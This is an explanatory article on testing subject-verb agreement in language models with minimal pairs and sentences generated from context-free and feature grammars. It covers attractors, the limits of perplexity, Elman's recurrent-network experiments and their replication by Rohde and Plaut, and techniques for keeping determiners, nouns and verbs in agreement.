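# Testing subject-verb agreement in language models with sentences generated from a context-free grammar

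## Agreement, grammars and language models: what the test consists of

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. Subject-verb agreement tests check whether it gives a higher probability to the verb form that matches the subject in number. After "the dogs", "bark" should be more probable than "barks". Researchers have run such tests on neural networks since the early 1990s. Some take sentences from a corpus, a large collection of existing text such as Wikipedia. Others write a small grammar and use a computer to generate thousands of sentences from it. The generated sentences tend to be dull and a little odd, but whoever wrote the grammar knows which noun is the subject of each one and does not have to rely on an automatic parser to find it.

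### Number agreement and attractors

Number agreement is the match in singular or plural between a subject and its verb, as in "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". English has rather little of it. NLTK's *Building Feature Based Grammars*, a textbook chapter that accompanies a Python toolkit for processing language, sets out the forms of a regular verb in the present tense: "runs" goes with a third-person singular subject, and "run" goes with everything else. In the past tense "walked" serves for one person or twenty. The verb "be" is the exception, because it has "was" and "were" in the past as well as "is" and "are" in the present. Test sentences therefore nearly always have an ordinary noun as subject and a present-tense verb, with "was/were" as an occasional extra. *Beyond Patching*, for example, a 2026 paper on finding the internal parts of a model that carry out a given task, has a list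 of about 1,100 verb pairs that includes both "is/are" and "was/were". (The ending -s can confuse a newcomer, since it marks the plural on a noun and the singular on a verb.)

Choosing the verb form is trivial when a sentence has only one noun. When it has more, the choice depends on which noun is the subject, and position alone doesn't determine that. In "The bankers knew the officer smiles", an example from Marvin and Linzen (2018), *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, "smiles" agrees with "officer" rather than with the first noun. In their other example, "The farmer near the parents smiles", it agrees with "farmer" rather than with the nearest noun. "Parents" is an attractor here, meaning a noun that is not the verb's subject, differs from the subject in number, and may cause the verb to agree with it instead. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability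 of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, apply the term only to nouns between the subject and the verb, and researchers usually count attractors this way. People also make attraction errors when speaking and reading, and psychologists' studies of these errors inspired most of the constructions that Marvin and Linzen test.

A test sentence can also have a subject that is neither the first noun nor the noun closest to the verb. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026), a study of how learners might pick up agreement from words that regularly occur together, used sentences made up of a prepositional phrase, the subject, another prepositional phrase and the verb, in that order. In "Behind the barns the farmer near the parents smiles", for example, the singular subject "farmer" comes between two plural nouns.

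### A small grammar, and what it fails to secure

A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which rewrites one category symbol as a sequence of symbols or words wherever that symbol occurs. The following toy version takes its first three rules from the NLTK chapter:

```
S   → NP VP
NP  → Det N
VP  → V
Det → this | these
N   → dog | dogs
V   → runs | run
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, Det for determiner, N for noun and V for verb. The vertical bar separates alternatives. Symbols such as NP are nonterminals, which some rule must still rewrite, and the words themselves are terminals. A derivation is the sequence of rule applications that turns the start symbol, S, into a sentence:

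```
S
NP VP             S → NP VP
Det N VP          NP → Det N
these N VP        Det → these
these dogs VP     N → dogs
these dogs V      VP → V
these dogs run    V → run
```

Linguists usually draw the same information as a tree, with S at the top and the words along the bottom.

Choosing "this" instead of "these" in the third step and "runs" instead of "run" in the last produces "this dogs runs". The grammar allows this because it is context-free, which means that the rule for V applies in the same way whatever the noun phrase contains. With two determiners, two nouns and two verbs, the grammar generates eight strings, and only "this dog runs" and "these dogs run" are correct English. If a researcher used the grammar unchanged, three quarters of the supposedly correct sentences in the test set would be wrong. Writing number into the categories, for instance with separate symbols for singular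 and plural noun phrases, fixes the problem and keeps the grammar context-free.

The toy grammar has no way of producing the farmer near the parents either. For that it needs a preposition (P), some more words, and two more rules:

```
NP → Det N PP
PP → P NP
```

A noun phrase can now contain a prepositional phrase, which contains a noun phrase, which can contain another prepositional phrase. NLTK's *Analyzing Sentence Structure* calls a grammar recursive when a category on the left side of a rule also appears on the right side, either in the same rule or, as with NP and PP, through another rule. A noun phrase such as "the farmer near the parents of the pilot behind the barns" can always be extended in the same way, so a grammar of a dozen rules generates infinitely many sentences.

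This is useful for agreement tests because each extra prepositional phrase puts another possible attractor between the subject and its verb, but it is more than most tests need. Marvin and Linzen built their test from templates, which they describe as context-free grammars without recursion. Each template fixes one sentence pattern and lets only the words vary. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) also uses a template, with an adjective and a subject noun, then zero to three prepositional phrases containing one attractor each, then the verb. Filling it from lists of 40 subject nouns, 88 attractor nouns and 180 verb pairs gave 2,800 test items, 700 for each number of attractors.

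### Comparing two probabilities

A language model takes the words so far and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole:

```
P(w1 w2 … wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wn | w1 … wn−1)
```

The bar inside the brackets means "given". Language models assign some probability to ungrammatical sentences too, as they should, because people do write them. A tester therefore cannot simply check whether their probability is zero.

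Testers use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect. Here that is the verb's number, so one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles" and "The farmer near the parents smile". The tester feeds the model the five words the sentences share, "The farmer near the parents", and compares the probabilities it gives the two verb forms as the next word, P(smiles) and P(smile). If P(smiles) is larger, the model has this item right, even if another word, such as "and" or "were", is more probable than either form. The score on a test is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical form the higher probability, and guessing gives 50 percent.

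Comparing the probabilities of the two complete sentences is nearly equivalent. The factors for the words before the verb are the same in both products and cancel, leaving those for the verb and any words after it.

Newman's *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation* gives an example with BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. For the sentence "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", BERT gave "are" a probability of 7.25 percent and "is" 0.08 percent. Most of the probability went to other words, but "are" was about ninety times as probable as "is", so the item counts as correct.

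The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, rather than asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that the answer to such a question depends on more than grammar. A model could have learned every rule of English and still fail to answer because its training text never contained the word "grammatical".

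They also explain why sentences must be compared only within a pair. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on whether it is well formed and on how likely anyone is to want to say it, and the second factor can outweigh the first. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than about several. Changing the noun had changed the message. An agreement test changes only the verb, so "The moons emerge" is compared with "The moons emerges", and the oddity of several moons affects both equally.

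A single probability cut-off, with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below, could not replace the pairs either. Recursion allows infinitely many grammatical sentences, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so all but a finite number must fall below any cut-off above zero, including one set at the probability of "this dogs runs". The problem also arises in practice, with shorter sentences. Hu and colleagues pooled the good and bad sentences from several English test sets and tried five ways of separating them by probability, some of which corrected for length or for rare words. None scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect, although the same models chose correctly in about 80 percent of the pairs.

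A single pair is weak evidence, since a model can get it right for the wrong reason. Marvin and Linzen therefore include all four combinations of singular and plural for the two nouns. The table shows how some crude rules of thumb would score on them.

| Beginning of sentence | Correct verb | Agree with the nearest noun | Always singular | Always plural after two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the parent | smiles | right | right | wrong |
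| The farmer near the parents | smiles | wrong | right | wrong |
| The farmers near the parent | smile | wrong | wrong | right |
| The farmers near the parents | smile | right | wrong | right |

Each of these rules scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. "Agree with the first noun" would score 100 percent, however, and no amount of extra vocabulary would expose it. It takes a different construction, such as the sentence about the bankers and the officer, where agreeing with the first noun fails whenever the two nouns differ in number. (Agreeing with the nearest noun is always right there, so that construction would not do by itself either.)

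Real models pass through stages like these. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small models of up to 410 million parameters from the start of training. At first "is" was more probable than "are" after almost every subject, so the models did well on singular subjects and badly on plural ones. Then accuracy on plural subjects rose sharply, except where a singular attractor stood before the verb, and accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor fell sharply. All the combinations improved together only later. The average accuracy over the combinations barely showed these changes.

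### Why perplexity does not show it

The usual measure of a language model is perplexity. One takes a text that was not in the training data, averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and undoes the logarithm:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wi | w1 … wi−1) )
```

N is the number of words, or of the word pieces that current models use. A perplexity of 70 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is still a central measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, proposes it as a common measure for comparing models from different developers.

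Perplexity covers everything that helps to predict a word, including set phrases, subject matter, knowledge of the world and grammar. Hard cases of agreement are a tiny part of that. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) counted attractors in a test set of 1.2 million Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had assembled. The verb had no attractor before it in 94.7 percent of the sentences, one in 4.3 percent, and two or more in about 1 percent. Linzen and colleagues had already found that a network given only a sentence's nouns, in order, could predict the verb's number about 95 percent of the time.

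By a rough calculation, agreement in sentences with attractors has little effect on perplexity. The test set has about 26.5 million words, and about 65,000 of its sentences have an attractor, so about one word in 400 is a verb of this kind. Suppose a model favours the right form nine to one on every such verb. If those odds were reversed, its accuracy on these sentences would drop from 100 percent to zero, but the average log probability per word would change by only about 0.005, which would raise a perplexity of 72.6 to 73.0. The test set tracks only one verb per sentence, so the true share of such verbs may be higher, but even doubling it would change perplexity by only about one percent.

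A model with better perplexity can be worse at agreement. Kuncoro and colleagues compared an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, with a model that builds a phrase-structure tree as it goes along. The LSTM had the better perplexity, 72.6 against 77.9. The tree-building model was slightly worse at agreement in sentences with no attractor or one, but it made around 30 percent fewer errors in sentences with four or five. Marvin and Linzen cite a similar result, in which a model with somewhat better perplexity than an LSTM made three times as many errors on difficult agreement.

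The perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 are even less relevant to subject-verb agreement. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figures come from a fixed sample of the company's own code. Such a sample probably contains few phrases like "the farmer near the parents".

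## The 1990s: Elman's generated sentences and the first recurrent networks

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a small neural network on sentences from a grammar only a little larger than the toy one above, then examined whether its next-word predictions respected agreement. The purpose was theoretical, since Fodor and Pylyshyn, two critics of neural networks as models of the mind, had questioned whether such networks could represent how small phrases combine into larger ones. A relative clause, such as "who Mary chases" in "boys who Mary chases feed cats", made a good test because it puts another noun and another verb between the subject and its own verb.

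### The grammar and its "additional restrictions"

Elman's rules amount to the following, with the singular and plural forms of each word set side by side:

```
S     → NP VP "."
NP    → N | N RC | PropN
RC    → who VP (NP) | who NP VP
VP    → V (NP)
PropN → Mary | John
N     → boy | boys | girl | girls | cat | cats | dog | dogs
V     → chases | chase | feeds | feed | sees | see |
        hears | hear | walks | walk | lives | live
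```

PropN stands for proper noun and RC for relative clause, and brackets mark optional items. The grammar has no determiners, so it generates sentences like "boy sees dogs". Elman says the vocabulary has 23 items, but the rules contain 24: eight common nouns, two names, twelve verbs, "who" and the full stop, which counts as a word. The grammar is recursive, since a noun phrase can contain a relative clause that contains another noun phrase.

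These rules allow "boys sees Mary". Half of the 120 possible pairings of the ten nouns with the twelve verbs disagree in number. Elman excludes these with a list of "additional restrictions" printed below the rules. Nouns and verbs must agree within a clause, and if a relative clause has no subject of its own, its verb must agree with the noun the clause modifies, as in "dogs who chase cats".

The list also covers objects. "Chase" and "feed" require one, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" cannot. In a relative clause, the object may come before the verb. "Dog who cat chases sees girl" is correct because "dog" is the object of "chases", and "dog who cat chases dog sees girl" is wrong for the same reason. The context-free rules alone would generate both, so they describe a larger language than the one Elman used. Elman does not explain how the program that generated the sentences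 applied the restrictions.

### The network and its four training sets

Elman used a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. It had 26 input units, one for each word plus a few spares. These fed into 10 intermediate units, then 70 hidden units, then another 10 intermediate units, and finally 26 output units, which stood for the possible next words. The network's only record of the sentence so far was a copy of the hidden units' activations, which it stored in 70 context units after each word and fed back into the hidden units with the next word.

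Each word had its own input unit, so the inputs for "dog" and "dogs" were no more similar than those for "dog" and "who". The network was trained only on grammatical sentences and had to learn from word order alone which words were nouns, which were plural and which verbs went with them.

Elman generated four sets of 10,000 sentences and trained the network on them in order, going through each set five times. Here, a complex sentence has at least one relative clause, and sentence lengths include the full stop.

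| Training set | Complex sentences | Mean length | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.46 words | 4 words |
| 2 | 25% | 3.92 words | 13 words |
| 3 | 50% | 4.38 words | 13 words |
| 4 | 75% | 6.02 words | 16 words |

Elman trained the network in stages because in pilot runs it had failed to learn when it received the full mixture from the start. After a period on simple sentences, it learned quickly and could go on to harder ones. In Elman's view, simple sentences show each pattern in its basic form, with the verb directly after its subject, and this gives the network a basis for learning the harder forms.

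The first set is much less varied than its size suggests. Each of the ten nouns can be the subject of 44 different simple sentences (four verbs with any of ten objects, and four verbs with none), which makes 440 in all. Each sentence therefore occurred more than twenty times on average. Only the complex sentences could show whether the network had learned anything beyond the simple sentences themselves.

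### What the network predicted

After training, Elman froze the network's weights and tested it on new sentences generated in the same way as the fourth set. The next word has no single right answer. After "boy", for example, the grammar allows six verbs and "who". Elman therefore counted how often each word followed a given beginning and compared these likelihoods with the network's outputs, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

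```
cosine = (p · q) / (|p| × |q|)
```

Here p is the list of outputs and q is the list of likelihoods. The cosine is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no word in common. The mean cosine was 0.852, with a standard deviation of 0.259.

That figure probably makes the network look worse than it was. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained similar networks on similar sentences and calculated the exact probability of every next word from their grammar. They also estimated these probabilities by counting continuations in 250,000 generated sentences, as Elman presumably had. The estimates had a cosine of only 0.934 with the exact probabilities, because many long sentence beginnings occur only once, and counting then assigns the whole probability to the one word that followed. Their best networks scored 0.929 against the estimates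 and 0.992 against the exact probabilities.

An average over all words has the same weakness as perplexity, since it mixes agreement with everything else. Elman acknowledged this and then plotted the network's outputs for particular sentences. After "boy" it activated the singular verbs and "who", and after "boys" the plural verbs and "who". In the important case, "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network predicted a plural verb after "chases", in agreement with "boys", even though the nearest noun and the verb just read are both singular. (Elman's text has "singular" instead of "plural" for this prediction, evidently a slip, because it adds that the verb has to agree with the first noun.) The network also predicted a verb here rather than a noun, although a noun always follows "chases" in a simple sentence.

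This is good evidence that the network did more than look at the previous word or two. It is weaker evidence than a modern score, because Elman describes the plotted sentences as representative of others with the same structure but does not count how many the network got right. A rule that makes the verb agree with the first noun would also produce a plural verb after "boys who Mary chases".

Elman then recorded the activations of the network's 70 hidden units after each word and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. One of these directions varied with the number of the main subject. In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which was in the training data, the hidden states differed along this direction from the first noun through the identical words "who boys chase". They converged at the main verb, after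 which the subject's number no longer matters.

### Why center embedding suffered more

Other directions encoded how deeply a clause was embedded. A relative clause moved the hidden units through roughly the same sequence of states as a main clause, but shifted to one side, and a clause inside that clause shifted them again. The network had only 70 units of limited precision to encode these shifts, so the encoding degraded after about three levels.

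Whether this did harm depended on the kind of sentence. Center embedding places one clause in the middle of another, as in Elman's example "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". The dogs chase, the girls see and the boys hear, so the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. All three nouns are plural, which makes agreement easy. In a variant such as "boy who girls who dog chases see hears", the network must store whether each noun is singular or plural and use the most recent one first. If it loses track of the level of embedding, it picks the wrong verb form.

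In a right-branching sentence, each new clause comes at the end, as in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy". Every verb follows its subject directly or with only "who" in between. The network can therefore get every verb right without retaining the earlier clauses, so an imprecise record of embedding depth does not reduce its accuracy.

Elman describes this difference without giving accuracy figures for each depth, and attributes the limit to the network's capacity. The training data may also have included too few deeply nested sentences. A center-embedded sentence with three nested relative clauses needs at least eleven words, counting the full stop. Rohde and Plaut matched the average sentence lengths of their training sets to Elman's, and fewer than 5 percent of the sentences in their most complex sets had more than nine words.

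### Did the network have to start small?

Elman (1993) turned the staged training into a general thesis about learning, "the importance of starting small". The network could also learn from the full mixture of sentences if its memory was faulty at first and gradually improved, but it failed if it had a full memory from the start. This suggested that a young child's limited memory might help the child learn a language.

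Rohde and Plaut tried to reproduce the effect and found the opposite. Their grammar was nearly the same as Elman's, with one more pair of verbs, but five versions of it also restricted which nouns and verbs could go together based on their meaning. For example, only humans could walk something, and the thing they walked had to be a dog. The five versions differed in how often these restrictions applied between a noun and its relative clause, from never to always. A sixth version, like Elman's grammar, had number agreement but no restrictions based on meaning.

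For each of the six versions, Rohde and Plaut trained 20 networks on the 75 percent complex set from the beginning and 20 in stages, for a total of 240 networks. Both groups made 26 passes through 10,000 sentences. Rohde and Plaut then measured how far the predictions of the best 16 networks in each condition diverged from the exact probabilities. The staged networks did not do better in any version, and they did worse overall, with a particular disadvantage on the version most like Elman's.

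Rohde and Plaut also checked whether staged training helped with agreement over long distances, since an average could hide such a benefit. They added up the probability that the networks assigned to words that could not grammatically come next. Networks that started with the full mixture assigned less probability to these words than networks trained in stages, at every position from the fifth word to the fourteenth.

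They found one case in which starting small clearly helped. In that case, the language had no dependencies between main and embedded clauses, not even in number, and the training set contained only complex sentences. Divergence was 0.064 with staged training and 0.105 without it.

Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed because of its settings, so they repeated the experiment with similar ones, including very small initial weights. Starting with the full mixture still gave a lower squared error, 0.088 against 0.107. With Rohde and Plaut's own settings, the error was 0.0042. The choice of settings therefore made about a twentyfold difference, far more than the order of the sentences did. Elman's pilot networks may have had poor settings, but this is an inference, because the rerun did not reproduce the pattern that Elman had reported.

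Rohde and Plaut (1999) later asked, in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, whether children need innate knowledge of grammar because nobody tells them which sentences are wrong. A 1967 proof by Gold is often cited as evidence that they do. It shows that most interesting classes of languages can't be learned from correct examples alone, but it allows the examples to arrive in virtually any manner. Rohde and Plaut answered, as they had in their 1997 paper, that real speech has regular statistics, and that a learner who keeps predicting the next word gets evidence from every failed prediction. Marcus (1999), in a reply with the same main title, discussed whether simple recurrent networks could make specialised learning devices unnecessary.

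*Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* (2018) reports experiments in which starting small helped people learn artificial grammars with center embedding, so the results for networks can't be assumed to hold for people.

### Network limits and human limits

People also have trouble with center embedding. Elman's example, "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", is hard to follow. "The planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded" is easier because the meanings of the words indicate who did what. Elman's network could not use meaning in this way, because any noun in its language could go with any verb that agreed with it in number.

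Christiansen and Chater (1999), in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, focused on comparing networks with people. They trained a network on simple artificial languages that contained center embedding, right-branching and cross-dependency. In a cross-dependency, which occurs in Dutch, the verbs come in the same order as their subjects. The three structures had the same order of difficulty for the network as for people. Christiansen and Chater concluded that one can explain people's limits without assuming a mental grammar that allows unlimited recursion and a separate memory that restricts its use.

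They also analysed the hidden units before and after training. They later wrote in *The language faculty that wasn't* (2015) that the network's design favours dependencies between nearby words from the outset, which suits right-branching, and that the network needs exposure to center-embedded sentences to overcome this. Capacity is therefore only part of the explanation for Elman's three levels. The match with people is qualitative, however, and a similar pattern of errors does not prove a similar mechanism. Steedman (1999), in *Connectionist Sentence Processing in Perspective*, argued that simple recurrent networks are more closely related to part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, than to parsers or grammars. Researchers returned to the question of depth from 2021, with nested clauses and much larger models.

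### One grammar for training and testing

In all these 1990s experiments, a grammar produced all the sentences used to train the networks, whereas Marvin and Linzen, described earlier, used one only to write test sentences for models that had learned from ordinary text. Some later software also generated training sentences from a grammar. Dale's *Random Sentences from a Generalized Phrase-Structure Grammar Interpreter* presents a short program, last modified in 2001, that reads a grammar from a file and writes random sentences as training input for a simple recurrent network.

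A researcher who trains a network only on artificial sentences knows all of its training data, can check whether a test sentence is new and, with a suitable grammar, can calculate the ideal prediction at every word. Some later studies returned to this method for such reasons.

Elman's training material was unusually favourable for learning agreement. Three quarters of the sentences in his last set had a relative clause, whereas few verbs in Wikipedia have any attractor before them. His result shows that a small network can learn agreement across a relative clause when most of its training sentences contain one, but not that a network would learn it from ordinary text, which has far fewer such sentences and a vocabulary of many thousands of words. Even within the artificial language, Elman left open whether the network could generalise to noun phrases with a structure absent from its training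 data.

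## How generators keep subject, determiner and verb in agreement

Elman excluded sentences like "boys sees Mary" with a list of restrictions outside the grammar rules. There are also three common ways to build agreement into the grammar itself, which differ mainly in how much the grammar writer has to do by hand.

### Splitting the categories by number

The most direct way to enforce agreement is to split each nonterminal that has grammatical number into a singular and a plural version. The toy rule S → NP VP becomes S → NP_sg VP_sg and S → NP_pl VP_pl, and the rules for noun phrases, verb phrases and words split in the same way. The grammar then cannot generate "This dogs runs", because NP_sg produces only singular determiners and nouns.

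*Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (White and Cotterell, 2021) used this method to study whether neural networks learn some word orders more easily than others. White and Cotterell generated 64 artificial languages that differed only in word order, and put number subscripts on the nonterminals so that every verb agreed with its subject. A network therefore had to retain the subject's number until it reached the verb. Because the words were invented, past-tense verbs could also have a plural marker, which English lacks.

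The drawback of splitting by number is that it doubles the number of rules, according to NLTK's chapter on feature grammars. Distinguishing first, second and third person as well would bring the total to six times the original. A grammar writer can avoid most of this in English, because a regular verb has only two present-tense forms. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (Ginn, 2024) tested whether a network designed to group words into phrases was better at detecting agreement errors. Ginn's grammar has one set of symbols for the third-person singular and another for everything else, so "I", "you" and "they" take the same verb forms as plural nouns.

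### A grammar with prepositional phrases and relative clauses

Five rules are enough for the constructions that agreement tests use most:

```
S    → NP_n VI_n
NP_n → Det_n N_n
NP_n → Det_n N_n P NP_m
NP_n → Det_n N_n that VT_n NP_m
NP_n → Det_n N_n that NP_m VT_m
```

VI is a verb that takes no object, such as "smiles", and VT is a verb that takes one, such as "admires". The subscripts n and m each stand for singular or plural. Each subscript keeps the same value throughout a rule, but n and m can differ. The last two rules add relative clauses, in which the noun they modify is either the subject ("the farmer that admires the pilots") or the object ("the farmer that the pilots admire").

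These are schematic rules, and a program needs the plain ones. The first two contain only n, so each stands for two plain rules. Each of the other three contains both n and m and stands for four, which makes 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16. The last schematic rule, for example, expands to:

```
NP_sg → Det_sg N_sg that NP_sg VT_sg
NP_sg → Det_sg N_sg that NP_pl VT_pl
NP_pl → Det_pl N_pl that NP_sg VT_sg
NP_pl → Det_pl N_pl that NP_pl VT_pl
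```

The grammar also needs rules for words, which do not count towards the 16:

```
Det_sg → the | this               Det_pl → the | these
N_sg   → farmer | pilot | dog     N_pl   → farmers | pilots | dogs
VI_sg  → smiles | swims           VI_pl  → smile | swim
VT_sg  → admires | loves          VT_pl  → admire | love
P      → near | behind
```

Here is a derivation with a relative clause:

```
S
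NP_sg VI_sg                                S → NP_sg VI_sg
Det_sg N_sg that NP_pl VT_pl VI_sg         NP_sg → Det_sg N_sg that NP_pl VT_pl
Det_sg N_sg that Det_pl N_pl VT_pl VI_sg   NP_pl → Det_pl N_pl
the farmer that the pilots admire smiles   six word rules
```

The first step makes the main subject and main verb singular. The second step uses a single rule to make both the noun phrase inside the relative clause and its verb plural. The later steps only fill in words, so "smiles" agrees with "farmer" and "admire" with "pilots". If the second step had used the other kind of relative clause, the result could have been "the farmer that admires the pilots smiles", where both verbs agree with "farmer".

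In this grammar the main verb always agrees with the first noun of the sentence, however many phrases come between them. A model that makes every verb agree with the first noun will therefore make errors only on the verb in a clause like "that the pilots admire", and only when the clause's subject and the first noun differ in number (n ≠ m).

Sometimes a researcher wants n and m to be the same. Replacing every m with n leaves ten plain rules and removes all the attractors. The training sentences in *Collocational bootstrapping* came from templates, but they also had no attractors, because the nouns in each sentence were either all singular or all plural. The sentences therefore fit both a rule that the verb agrees with the subject and a rule that it agrees with another noun, so the experiment could examine whether other regularities in the data led the network to the right rule.

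### Features with shared variables

Writing out 16 rules is easy, but the number grows quickly. If n and m could each take six values, for three persons in two numbers, the first two schematic rules would expand to six plain rules each and the other three to 36 each, which makes 120. Feature grammars avoid this by storing number as a labelled value on a single symbol. In NLTK's notation, the same grammar is:

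```
S          → NP[NUM=?n] VI[NUM=?n]
NP[NUM=?n] → Det[NUM=?n] N[NUM=?n]
NP[NUM=?n] → Det[NUM=?n] N[NUM=?n] P NP
NP[NUM=?n] → Det[NUM=?n] N[NUM=?n] that VT[NUM=?n] NP
NP[NUM=?n] → Det[NUM=?n] N[NUM=?n] that NP[NUM=?m] VT[NUM=?m]
```

NUM is the feature, and ?n is a variable that can be singular or plural but must have the same value throughout the rule. The noun phrase at the end of the third and fourth rules has no variable, because its number does not affect anything else in the rule.

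When a program applies such a rule, it tries to merge the features of the parts, an operation called unification. NLTK's *Sample usage for featgram* shows that merging "number: singular" with "person: third" gives a bundle with both values, whereas merging two different values for the same feature fails. The same page has a small grammar that passes number, person and gender through one variable, so adding another feature to the bundle does not add any rules. In "these girls", the determiner contributes the third person, the noun contributes the feminine gender, and both contribute the plural.

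A feature grammar of this kind can describe only languages that a plain context-free grammar can also describe. Its features have a finite set of values, so a program can write out every combination, which is one way of implementing them according to NLTK. Features are more convenient, especially with large vocabularies. For *BLiMP*, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) annotated over 3,000 vocabulary items with grammatical and semantic features. Their scripts fill each template with words whose features fit.

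A missing feature is easy to overlook. NLTK's sample grammar doesn't specify a number for "several", just as it doesn't for "the", so it accepts "several dog disappears". It also lets any noun form a noun phrase without a determiner, so it accepts "dog disappears". Neither problem matters in a textbook demonstration that parses "Kim likes children", but a program that generated sentences from the same grammar would produce "several dog disappears" and label it correct.

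### Constraints between two places in the tree

Features are less convenient when the verb depends on the particular noun and not just its number, as in Rohde and Plaut's artificial languages, where meaning restricted which verbs could go with which nouns. A grammar writer would need many more categories and would have to set each word's probability again in each one. Rohde's program, described in *The Simple Language Generator* (1999), takes a simple grammar with probabilities and a set of constraints, and works out the additional categories itself.

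A constraint connects two places in the derivation tree. The source path leads from a node down to the place where the generator makes a choice, and the goal path leads from the same node to the place that must conform to that choice. For agreement in the toy grammar, both paths start at S. The source path goes through NP to the noun, and the goal path goes through VP to the verb. The constraint specifies which verbs are allowed with each noun.

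The program applies a constraint by filtering probabilities. Suppose the grammar gives "walks", "walk", "lives" and "live" a probability of 0.25 each. If the noun is "boy", the filter sets "walk" and "live" to zero and raises "walks" and "lives" to 0.5, so the total is still one. The program does this for every possible noun before it generates anything, and copies the symbols along the two paths where needed. The result is an ordinary context-free grammar with probabilities, from which one can calculate the exact probability of every next word, as Rohde and Plaut did for their networks.

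A cruder alternative is to generate sentences without enforcing agreement and discard those with errors. This also leaves only correct sentences, but it changes how common each structure is. If three quarters of the raw sentences have two verbs, the rest have one, and each verb has an even chance of agreeing, then a quarter of the two-verb sentences and half of the others remain. The share of two-verb sentences falls from 75 to 60 percent. Filtering the verb's probabilities leaves that share at 75 percent because it affects only the choice of verb.

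### Determiners

"This", "that", "a" and "every" take singular nouns, while "these", "those", "several" and "all" (as in "all dogs") take plural ones. "The" takes either, so a grammar with split categories has to list it twice, under Det_sg and Det_pl, while a feature grammar lists it once and leaves its number unspecified.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, which need not be the noun, as in "an author" but "a young author". A generator can handle this by further dividing its nouns and adjectives according to whether they begin with a vowel sound, or by correcting the article after generating the sentence. Correcting the article requires a pronunciation list, because spelling does not always show the sound, as in "an hour" and "a uniform". It is easier to avoid the problem. Ginn's grammar contains "a", but all its nouns and adjectives, such as "rutabaga"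 and "sparkling", begin with a consonant. Marvin and Linzen's template for simple agreement has "the" as its only determiner.

Another reason to prefer "the" is that it doesn't show whether the noun is singular or plural. In "these farmers near the pilot smile", a model could choose "smile" correctly by relying on "these" and ignoring the ending of "farmers". In "the farmers near the pilot smile", only the ending of "farmers" marks the subject as plural before the verb. Determiners also matter for the attractor, because "the farmer near these pilots" marks the misleading plural twice and the correct singular once, which may make the item harder for reasons unrelated to sentence structure.

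"The" also lets researchers compare singular and plural subjects by changing only one word. *Beyond Patching* compares "The song the ministers admire" with "The songs the ministers admire". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of the parts of a model that handle agreement, likewise changes only the subject's number in sentences such as "The guard near the doctors". With "this guard" and "these guards", two words would change, and a researcher looking for where the model stores the subject's number would have to separate the effect of the determiner from that of the noun.

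Because "these" also marks number, it helps when the noun alone doesn't show whether it is singular or plural. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* taught models an invented noun and its plural with 30 short texts, including "A single [wug]" and "Several [wugs]", where brackets mark words new to the model. The determiner was meant to show the noun's number, since the model had no other way to learn which form was plural.

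A generator that mixes determiners should use "the" equally often with singular and plural nouns. In Ginn's grammar, a singular noun phrase begins with "the" or "a", and a plural one with "the", "these" or "those", with each option equally likely. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, 60 percent of the nouns after "the" are singular. Although "the" is grammatically neutral, it is then weak evidence that the noun is singular, and a network trained on the sentences can learn to use it.

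### Making the ungrammatical twin

To make the ungrammatical half of a minimal pair, the generator does not have to search the sentence for its verb, because the derivation already records where each verb is and which noun it agrees with. It goes to the VI_sg node in the derivation above, replaces "smiles" with "smile", and leaves everything else alone:

```
the farmer that the pilots admire smiles
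the farmer that the pilots admire smile      (VI changed)
the farmer that the pilots admires smiles    (VT changed)
```

Either the second or the third line could be paired with the first, but the two pairs test different things. Marvin and Linzen make both kinds of pair but never change two verbs at once, because the difference in probability would then combine two errors. Ginn's program changes one randomly chosen verb, although one of the printed examples, "the dogs that hugs the ducks barks", has two wrong verbs. A second error matters less in Ginn's experiment, where the network only has to decide whether a sentence contains an error.

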